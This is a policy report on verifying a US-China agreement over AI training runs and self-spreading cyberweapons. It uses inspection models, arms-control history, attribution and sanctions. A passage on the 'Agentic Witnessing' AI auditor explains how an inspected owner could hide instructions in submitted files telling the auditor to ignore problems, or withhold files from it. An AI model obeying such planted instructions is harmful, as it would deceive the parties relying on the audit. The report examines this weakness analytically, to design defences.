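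In an invented example where S is 4, G is 20, k is 0.2 and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, inspectors must detect at least 39 percent of attempts. If AI doubles the chance of success to 20 percent, they must detect at least 94 percent. When a state can build a weapon quickly, its rival needs far more access to be confident of catching it in time.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, beyond which the watching state learns so much about its rival that it would rather attack or build its own weapons than keep the deal. Suppose that, in the example, any inspection that could detect more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal too much. The states could then agree in the first case, at any detection level between 39 and 60 percent, but in the second case no level would meet both requirements. The model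 implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always find a level that worked, and detection would never have to be perfect.

Iraq is a clear example of how weapons inspections can expose other secrets. The Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could learn how to kill him. He had reason to fear this because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

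Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened these sites safely. That is hard to establish, because Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But their explanation fits well with where Iraq resisted inspection, which suggests that a state that refuses inspectors is not always hiding a violation.

### What a cyber unit would have to show

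Inspecting a military cyber unit raises much the same problem as inspecting Saddam's security office. The example agreement in this report permits closely supervised espionage, so the same people may use the same machines for permitted and forbidden work. An inspector looking for a system that spreads by itself could also discover which foreign networks the unit had entered, and how.

The unit's stored exploits are a worse problem. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but an exploit for a secret flaw is valuable only while nobody else knows about the flaw. Once an inspector has seen the exploit, her government can repair its own computers and use the same flaw against other countries. The unit could hand over a hash of the file instead, but that would prove only that it held some file on a certain date, not that the file was an exploit.

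States may also want to hide how few weapons they have. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which it considered tolerable only as long as other countries did not find out. A cyber unit with fewer working exploits than its rivals believe would have the same reason to keep inspectors away.

AI makes one part of inspection easier because an AI system's strength lies largely in its skill at finding flaws, which inspectors can observe without seeing any real exploit. They could plant flaws in a practice network and watch the system attack it. The unit's existing exploits would stay secret, although inspectors would learn something about the system's methods and the unit could still hide its best system.

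Commercial laboratories could probably agree to some form of inspection, because their secrets are mostly valuable to competitors and tests at a neutral site could protect many of them. For military cyber units, any access that would catch a hidden system would probably reveal too much for either government to accept, and insisting on it might prevent an agreement. It would be better to leave these units closed to routine inspection and rely on evidence from victims' networks that a weapon has been released.

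### How earlier negotiators settled the argument

Earlier negotiators faced the same choice. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites because seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet government also regarded compulsory visits as a cover for espionage.

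The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached agreement. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. Negotiators on cyberweapons could similarly agree to ban the release of worms but set no rule about what either state builds in private.

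By the 1980s the same two governments were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors might even have been able to demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal plant. American officials decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited factories that made stealth technology and radar.

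The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was more selective, allowing short-notice visits to listed sites and continuous monitoring at the gates of one production facility in each country. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed a radiation detector that could distinguish them by measuring neutrons. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different neutron patterns, and inspectors could identify a missile without opening it.

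A separate X-ray scanner at the gate of the Soviet factory checked the dimensions of a missile's second stage, which also differed between the two types. Although the scanner was designed to reveal almost nothing, the Soviet side later complained that it had collected images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

The detector worked because there was a measurable physical difference between the forbidden object and the permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. No instrument can show in advance that a model will cause harm, and research into models' inner workings has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

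The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors much broader rights on paper. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, explains that any member can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, to be carried out without delay. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests (IDSA, 2013).

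The inspected state cannot simply refuse, but it has the right to managed access, which lets it shield unrelated secrets. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the site. This can be a reasonable compromise at a chemical plant, because traces of a nerve agent are hard to remove from pipes and walls. At a data centre or cyber unit, the evidence is on the computers, where somebody could erase it in minutes. A cyber version of the rule would have to preserve the evidence first. For example, the host could disconnect and seal the machines while the inspectors watch, and the two sides could argue afterwards about what to open.

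No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not ask for an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". The convention's secretariat must always be ready to conduct one and must report any problems, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The possibility of an inspection may have discouraged some cheating. Governments may also fear an embarrassing search that finds nothing, or a request in return. Nobody knows how well managed access would work when a state had something serious to hide.

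Members of the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on inspections. Negotiations on a protocol to add them collapsed in 2001, and members gave up the effort a year later. The United States opposed the protocol partly to protect its own biodefence programme. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds a practical objection to the familiar ones about dual use and trade secrets. Laboratory staff can remove evidence quickly, it points out, and a cyber unit could do so even faster.

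Members of the convention exchange voluntary annual reports, but 74 of the 113 states that submitted one restricted who could read it. In September 2025, Trump announced that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention. By that December, members had got only as far as draft reports recommending a new working group on compliance and verification. If the agreement in the running case required states to declare training runs but gave nobody the right to check the declarations, it would probably develop similarly.

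### Counting the agreements

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms-control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth level, which has no oversight, is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

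The count came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it gives minor and major agreements the same weight. The categories are also rough. Wan and colleagues mention the American-Soviet SALT talks as part of a system of independent inspection, though SALT relied on each side's own satellites. Agreements without formal oversight could still be monitored. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors because spies and newspapers could report on a battleship under construction.

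The figures are good evidence that inspection is unusual and that states have recently accepted very little of it, but they cannot show that agreements without inspectors fail. To test that, researchers would have to compare how well states complied at each level, allowing for how easy each weapon was to see from outside.

### Revealing the answer and nothing else

A third party could ease the conflict between transparency and security by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle, but both states would have to trust the inspector to report honestly and keep everything else secret. The CIA's infiltration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq shows how that trust can fail.

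Daley would design inspections to limit what inspectors learn, a requirement he calls "filterability". The fact that inspectors need, such as whether a training run stayed below the threshold, should be separable from everything else they might learn. The inspected state should also be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before a method was used, its designers would have to measure what it leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other information.

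Combining answers is a serious risk. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory's runs were legal could reveal how often it starts a new experiment. Someone who also had satellite images, hiring records and electricity data might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. States could also store the answers and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself, because a worried state restricts what it shares, and its rival then becomes more doubtful and asks for more access, which worries the first state further.

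He cites work on minimal-disclosure tests, which measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He adds that this work does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government. Safeguards on official inspections also cannot limit what a state's spies learn by other means.

The most detailed proposal replaces the human inspector with an AI. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes running an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier. The auditor can read the owner's private files, including code too complicated to check with a zero-knowledge proof. An outside party sends it yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program contains a certain safeguard. It may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks anything else.

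With four possible replies, each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak no more than 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a large model, but four sessions could in theory reveal all of a 256-bit secret key. The owner would therefore have to limit the number of sessions as well as the questions in each.

The number of bits an inspection reveals is a poor measure of the damage to a cyber unit. An honest answer to "Do you have a working attack on our railway signals?" takes at most two bits and might be the unit's most valuable secret. The two states would have to agree in advance on a list of permitted questions, and they would probably argue over it as they once argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

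The owner could also try to deceive the auditor. At the start of a session, the owner commits to a fingerprint of every file it submits, so it cannot change the files halfway through. But it chooses which files to submit, and the auditor knows nothing about the others. The owner can also hide instructions in a file telling the auditor to ignore problems. Rowstron accepts that the auditor cannot avoid reading these instructions if it has to read the files. He proposes keeping a signed record of everything the auditor read, which would expose the trick later. However, only the owner can decrypt the detailed version, and while a court might order a company to hand it over, no court could compel the United States or China to do so.

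Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, checking five properties of each. It could tell the right code from wrong code he substituted as a control. The test is useful, but academic authors have much less reason to deceive an auditor than a cyber unit would. The prototype could also send its questions to an outside company's more capable model, which would then see some of the private data. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to allow this if the company were American. Rowstron expects sealed AI chips to solve this problem eventually, though both states would then have to trust the chips.

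Rival powers have used only one of these methods, the INF devices, and those measured missiles. The minimal-disclosure tests, Mittelsteadt's verification zones and Agentic Witnessing have not been tried against a government that wanted to defeat them. Washington and Beijing could begin testing whether these methods would hold up before they had a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley recommends a similar effort for AI in much shorter cycles, with laboratories, chip makers and security specialists testing what each method detects and which secrets it exposes. The two countries could start with separate national exercises, which would not require either to admit foreign inspectors.

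## Deciding how much detection is enough and who broke the agreement

Evidence of cheating helps the injured state only if it arrives in time to act on. The United States and China would therefore have to decide how quickly they need to detect a breach and how many false accusations they can tolerate. If an attack spread through their networks, they would also have to establish who had launched it.

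### How soon a finding has to come

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two AI powers pause development of their most advanced systems. If one secretly resumes, the other has a limited time, called the response window, to find out, restart its own work and keep its position. In the main example, the weaker state would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused, so the leader's response window is 12 months.

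Monitoring finds evidence at random times, averaging m findings a month while the cheating continues. If the window lasts w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. For example, with 0.1 findings a month and a 12-month window, the chance is about 70 percent.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what each state stands to gain. In the earlier notation, Gan sets T at 3.2, R at 2.5, P at 1.0 and S at 0.6. Both states would therefore cheat if nobody were watching. A cheater that escapes notice gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts, the two race, and the cheater gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, while complying is worth 2.5. The two are equal when q is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

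Monitoring that would miss 68 percent of attempts can therefore be enough to deter them, because the cheater risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. But a government may want more protection in case its rival values winning more than it seems to. If the government will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, e^(−mw) can be no more than 0.1, so m must be at least ln(10)/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.19 findings a month, or an average wait of just over five months for a finding.

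| Goal | Chance of timely detection | Findings per month | Average wait | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make cheating unprofitable | 32% | 0.032 | 31 months | 0.9 |
| Buy as much monitoring as the agreement is worth | 49% | 0.056 | 18 months | 1.5 |
| Let no more than 10% of attempts succeed | 90% | 0.19 | 5 months | 5.2 |

The costs are in the same units as the payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The 10 percent standard costs over three times that, so monitoring would have to become about 70 percent cheaper before either state accepted the standard. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact figures matter less than the large gap between what it takes to deter a rival and what it takes to be nearly sure of catching it.

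The result also rests on the strong assumptions that every finding is true and that a cheater cannot stop its programme and hide the evidence. The injured state must also prefer racing (1.0) to staying paused while its rival advances (0.6). If it thought a race so dangerous that it would rather be cheated, its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

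Gan's main conclusion is that the window shrinks, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a state that starts cheating later catches up faster. The window falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would seem sensible at signing but be too slow a year later. In the example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens after 10.9 months if the injured state needs two months to restart its programme.

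The 12-month window does not apply to the running case, in which both states may keep developing AI. For an undeclared training run, the window might be the months between the start of the run and the first use of the finished model. For a worm, it might be days. The 10 percent standard requires the average wait for evidence to be at most about 43 percent of the window, whatever the window's length. If a worm would do most of its damage in a week, evidence would have to arrive within about three days on average.

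### When the alarm is wrong

Gan leaves false findings out of the model, but real monitoring would produce them. Suppose that the two states suspect 1,000 sites and that 2 percent of them, or 20, are in breach. A test that catches 90 percent of breaches will flag 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, it will flag 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites are in breach, so a government that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 73 percent of the time, even though the test sounds accurate.

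If a second test were equally good and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 87 percent of the sites that failed both would be in breach. The second test should check something different, such as staff records, because a climate simulation that sets off a power sensor once will probably set it off again. Requiring two failures also lets more cheaters through, because only 81 percent of sites in breach would fail both tests.

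Choosing sites more carefully can help as much as a better test. If intelligence narrowed the list until 20 percent of its sites were in breach, a site flagged once would be in breach about 82 percent of the time.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from complying if its rival may punish it anyway. With Gan's payoffs, a 10 percent chance that a false finding ends the agreement lowers the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35. The detection rate needed to deter cheating then rises from 32 to about 39 percent.

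However, checking a flagged site before responding uses up part of the window. Daley therefore recommends a rapid challenge process and monitoring during the training run. He observes that if inspectors find a forbidden run only after its owner has finished and copied the model, they have provided information but not a warning.

### Who decides what is adequate

Engineers can estimate how often a test misses a breach or raises a false alarm, but they cannot determine how many misses a country should accept. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft describes verification as "a judgment, made at the political level".

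In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) asked why governments had agreed on verification for some arms-control accords but not others. Daley draws on Gallagher's history to explain how arguments about technology can hide arguments about policy. One such argument concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but a cheater would have needed suitable rock, a huge excavation and some way to contain the explosion and hide the work. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater would manage all of this and concluded that nobody could verify a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and how much a cheater would lose if caught. Governments could not decide which standard to adopt on the science alone.

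A compute threshold would lead to the same argument. Somebody has to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. An opponent can present every imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

Daley suggests testing evasion methods before the treaty debate begins. The testers would agree beforehand on what a cheater could do, disclose who paid them, have others repeat their work and report how uncertain the results were. A panel with security clearances could handle the most sensitive tests. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close, though a legislature would still have to decide how much risk to take.

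The standard for adequate verification can also change while the monitoring instruments stay the same. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* observed in 1985 that technical problems stay solved once they are solved, but that détente can become confrontation almost overnight. AMC Insights (2026) scored arms-control treaties by the intensity of their verification and gave START I 58.7, the INF Treaty 53.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. It concluded that the politics of the negotiations explained the unusual scores better than the danger of the weapons did. Any such scoring involves judgment, but it would be hard to justify the gap by arguing that biological weapons need less monitoring than missiles.

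The two states could at least base their standard on the harm a breach might cause. According to Gan, an American assessment of START verification in 1989 considered the strategic significance of cheating and the time available for countermeasures, as well as the collection of information. The two states might require a 90 percent chance of catching a run ten times over the threshold before it finished, and accept a much lower chance of catching one barely over it.

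### Building a weapon and using one

Accusing a state of building a forbidden system requires different evidence from accusing it of using one. Evidence of building comes from a data centre, an engineer or a leaked document. The responsible state is usually clear because the site is on its territory, but it is harder to establish what the system was for. After a release, copies of a worm on thousands of machines show that something forbidden has happened, but investigators still have to establish who did it.

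Evidence of who built a cyberweapon is poor evidence of who used it. The WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, spread using an attack program that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and lost to thieves. An investigator who blamed the program's original author would have accused the wrong country. AI makes this mistake easier, since a worm that runs on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models may have no connection to China.

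The agreement should therefore treat failing to declare a training run, building a banned system and releasing it as separate breaches, so that proof of any one would be enough.

### Naming the attacker

Investigators of a cyber operation begin with traces such as malicious files, the addresses of the machines that sent them and the times when the intruders worked. They use these traces to reconstruct what happened, then compare the attackers' methods with those of known groups (Kuehn, 2023). They then try to link the group to a government's political or military leaders. Investigators rarely catch the intruders in the act, and each step adds some uncertainty. They may have strong evidence that a group carried out an attack but only weak evidence that a government ordered it.

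Comparing methods may be less useful when an autonomous system carries out the attack. Human hackers reuse tools and have habits, but a system that writes new code for each target may not have a recognisable style. Investigators could still learn something from the servers that controlled the attack or, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, from the company whose model the attackers used.

Most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer, according to the *Attribution Tracker* from EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents. The United States and Britain took seven months to make their public accusation over WannaCry. Governments may be certain sooner, since they often know more than they publish. Even so, a four-month investigation would take up a third of the window in Gan's example and would be far too slow for a worm that does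 its damage in a week.

Who makes an accusation also affects whether others believe it. EuRepoC records more attributions from the United States than from any other country, and most attributions point to groups in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. interface's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compared 164 official accusations by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, 109 of them from the United States. An American official may see these figures as a record of who attacks and who has the skill to detect it, while a Chinese official may see a rival that accuses its enemies and stays quiet about its own operations and those of its friends.

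Joint accusations by several countries might persuade more people, but EuRepoC finds them exceptionally rare. Mueller and colleagues argued in 2018 for new institutions that could make attribution more credible than one country "pointing its finger" at an adversary. The Carnegie Endowment and a Chinese partner have compared how the United States and China view public accusations. That work could help diplomats agree on procedures, though an accused government would still have a strong incentive to deny the charge.

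### When a state is responsible

Attribution has legal consequences as well as diplomatic ones. Eichensehr (2020) notes that an American charge of economic espionage requires the involvement of a foreign government, and that attribution can affect whether an insurer pays. Under international law, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The usual guide to these rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

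The simplest case is an attack by a government's own soldiers or spies. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs as the conduct of the state. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the final step. A government that let an AI system choose its own targets could not escape responsibility by saying no officer had picked them.

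A criminal group or private firm is harder to connect to a state. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. The Court did not hold the United States responsible for the Contra rebels' own abuses, although it had financed, organised and equipped them, selected targets and helped plan their operations. Under that test, a government could supply hackers with an AI system and a list of targets without necessarily becoming responsible for what they did.

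The agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by making each state responsible for what happens on its territory. Each could promise that its declaration would include every large training run in the country, whoever carried it out. An undeclared run by a private company would then put the state in breach, even if officials knew nothing about it. Each state could also promise to investigate and stop any self-spreading attack launched from its territory. Against a state that hosts a criminal group, these duties would be easier to enforce than a rule requiring proof of who gave the orders.

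A system may also go beyond its instructions. The 2001 articles hold a state responsible when its officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, and the same reasoning should apply to software they have deployed. Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that makes a state responsible for its systems' autonomous actions unless it can show that the system scored well enough on a measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The measure's weights are illustrative, and none of the 11 past operations they scored would have passed. The exception still seems unwise for worms, since it would give a state an excuse when its worm exceeds those limits, which is the case both sides fear. The clause on release should cover accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

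The victim may still need to respond differently to an accident than to a deliberate attack, and may have little time to tell them apart. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson warned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and that the country under attack might not know whether its rival had ordered the action. Jiang worried that one side's automatic defences might look like an attack to the other.

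A state could use the incident channel agreed in September to say that an operation was accidental, but only if the other side answered. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

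Kenny warns in *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State* that outsiders often cannot tell from open sources whether the evidence behind an accusation meets the legal threshold. Nayak and colleagues would exclude accusations that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. This rule would protect states from invented charges, but it would also protect a cheater whenever the proof came from a spy or an intercepted signal. Letting a small panel see such evidence under seal, as some international criminal courts do, might be a workable compromise if both governments trusted the panel.

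### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars of this type only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

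Nobody disputed who was building the radar. The American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for such questions, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet side replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty exempted. American analysts thought it could not track space launches.

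The commission could consider compliance questions but had no power to decide them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and complained that the problem was violations.

Soviet officials knew that the complaint was justified. Katayev (1986) acknowledged in an internal note that December that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. In public, the government stood by its explanation and made countercharges about an American radar planned for Fylingdales in England. It also let American visitors tour the site in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* speculated at the time that the tour might be a tacit admission of a mistake.

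By August 1988 the United States was threatening to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) also ruled out any new agreement on strategic weapons while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and said that halting construction would not be enough. The US State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* included an option meant to make dismantling easier to accept, in which the Soviet Union would take down the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site.

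In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar completely. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he implied the armed forces had misled civilian leaders. That may be partly true, but Katayev had written his note nearly three years earlier. Mikhail Gorbachev's government changed its position because it wanted the next arms agreement more than the radar.

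### The missile that Russia denied

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia probably began secretly developing a banned missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

Russia exploited an exemption in the INF Treaty that let a state test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains that Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

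American intelligence noticed worrying activity as early as 2008. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. Russia seems to have deployed the missile in December 2016.

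The United States had to decide how much evidence to reveal. The Diplomat (2018) explained that proving the missiles from the two launchers were the same would presumably have required intercepted telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. If the United States had shown Russia the intercepts, Russia could have learned how to hide its next test. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation, and that it acknowledged the missile existed only after Washington published its Russian name. Russia then insisted that the missile could not reach the forbidden range.

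In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it was legal, if the United States did the same for its missile-defence launchers in Romania. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway, but American and NATO officials did not attend. They had good reason to stay away, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August.

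Stronger public evidence appeared years later. In a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post in February 2026, two experts said that photographs of debris from strikes on Ukraine strongly indicated that the 9M729 had been used. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. Russia still denied that the missile violated the treaty.

### Who should judge a breach

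American analysts appear to have been right in both disputes, but they could not make the other side admit it. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that joint commissions had settled many technical issues, but that the outcome of serious disputes often depended more on politics. A commission with equal numbers of delegates from two countries cannot rule against either country unless that country's own delegates agree.

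The Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished when Moscow gave it up, so six years of argument did the United States little harm. Russia, by contrast, put the 9M729 missile into service while diplomats were still discussing it. A hidden training run would be more like the missile, because a laboratory could finish it within months.

In the running case, each government would keep the final decision on whether to call something a breach, since neither would let foreigners make it. But they could ask someone else to establish the facts. Daley proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with the chip inventory and request access to a site when the evidence was inconsistent. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. The United States already divides this work similarly at home. Intelligence agencies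 analyse the evidence and, as Coats noted, policymakers determine whether it amounts to a violation.

An international body could assign blame more independently. In 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted, over Russia's objections, to let the convention's secretariat identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Syria rejected the findings, but other governments could rely on them without trusting American intelligence. The United States and China might accept similar investigations of worms, which harm many countries, more readily than investigations of training runs, which would expose their secrets to the investigators.

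The agreement could also be worded to leave less room for dispute. In both disputes, the accused state used an exemption that depended on purpose, either space tracking or a missile's eventual deployment at sea or in the air. The duty to declare large training runs should therefore have no exemption for medical or scientific work.

The accused state also needs a reason to admit a mistake. IFSH's *UNIDIR Paper on the History of US-Russian Arms Control Compliance* describes a Russian view that concessions lose their value when the other side later leaves the treaty they were meant to save. The Soviet Union gave up its radar to preserve the ABM Treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2002. A Chinese or American leader deciding whether to open a suspect data centre might remember this. A long notice period for withdrawal would offer some protection, provided it did not stop a state from responding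 quickly to a serious breach.

The secretariat would also need deadlines, such as two weeks to report on a suspected training run and a day or two to report on a spreading attack. If its American and Chinese members disagreed, it should send both governments the evidence both members accepted and a list of the points in dispute, so that neither side could delay a response by refusing to sign.

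## Why sanctions are weak between powerful states

If a secretariat reported a hidden training run, the injured government would have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators paid too little attention to this decision. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", he argued that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

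### Why a proven breach may go unanswered

Iklé (1960) divided the possible consequences of detected cheating into four kinds in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically. The injured country may also rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement, or go further and make the violator worse off than before.

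*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's doubts about how states and world opinion would respond to violations. An injured government may care more about other plans, such as a trade deal or a summit, than about responding to one breach. World opinion forgets quickly, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and were unlikely to last without military measures to back them.

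Merely restoring the old balance is also a poor deterrent. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheater that gets caught ends up roughly where it would have been without a treaty.

Roberts adds a problem Iklé did not foresee, which is that when many countries belong to an agreement, a breach may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in making North Korea keep its nuclear promises, and East Asian governments showed little interest in making Iraq keep its own. If China hid a training run, Brazil and Indonesia might see no reason to give up Chinese trade over it.

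### Votes, treaty rights and blame

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, so an accused permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly governments. In 2023, for example, Russia vetoed an extension of UN sanctions on Mali (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*).

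Members of an agreement can also take away a violator's rights under it, such as a vote in its governing body. This usually requires a vote of the other members and does them little harm. An agreement between two states has no other members, and each side's most valuable right is the other's compliance. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Each government then knew less about the other's missiles, so the penalty also hurt the country that imposed it.

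Withholding a future benefit can work better, as it did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but only if the violator wants the benefit.

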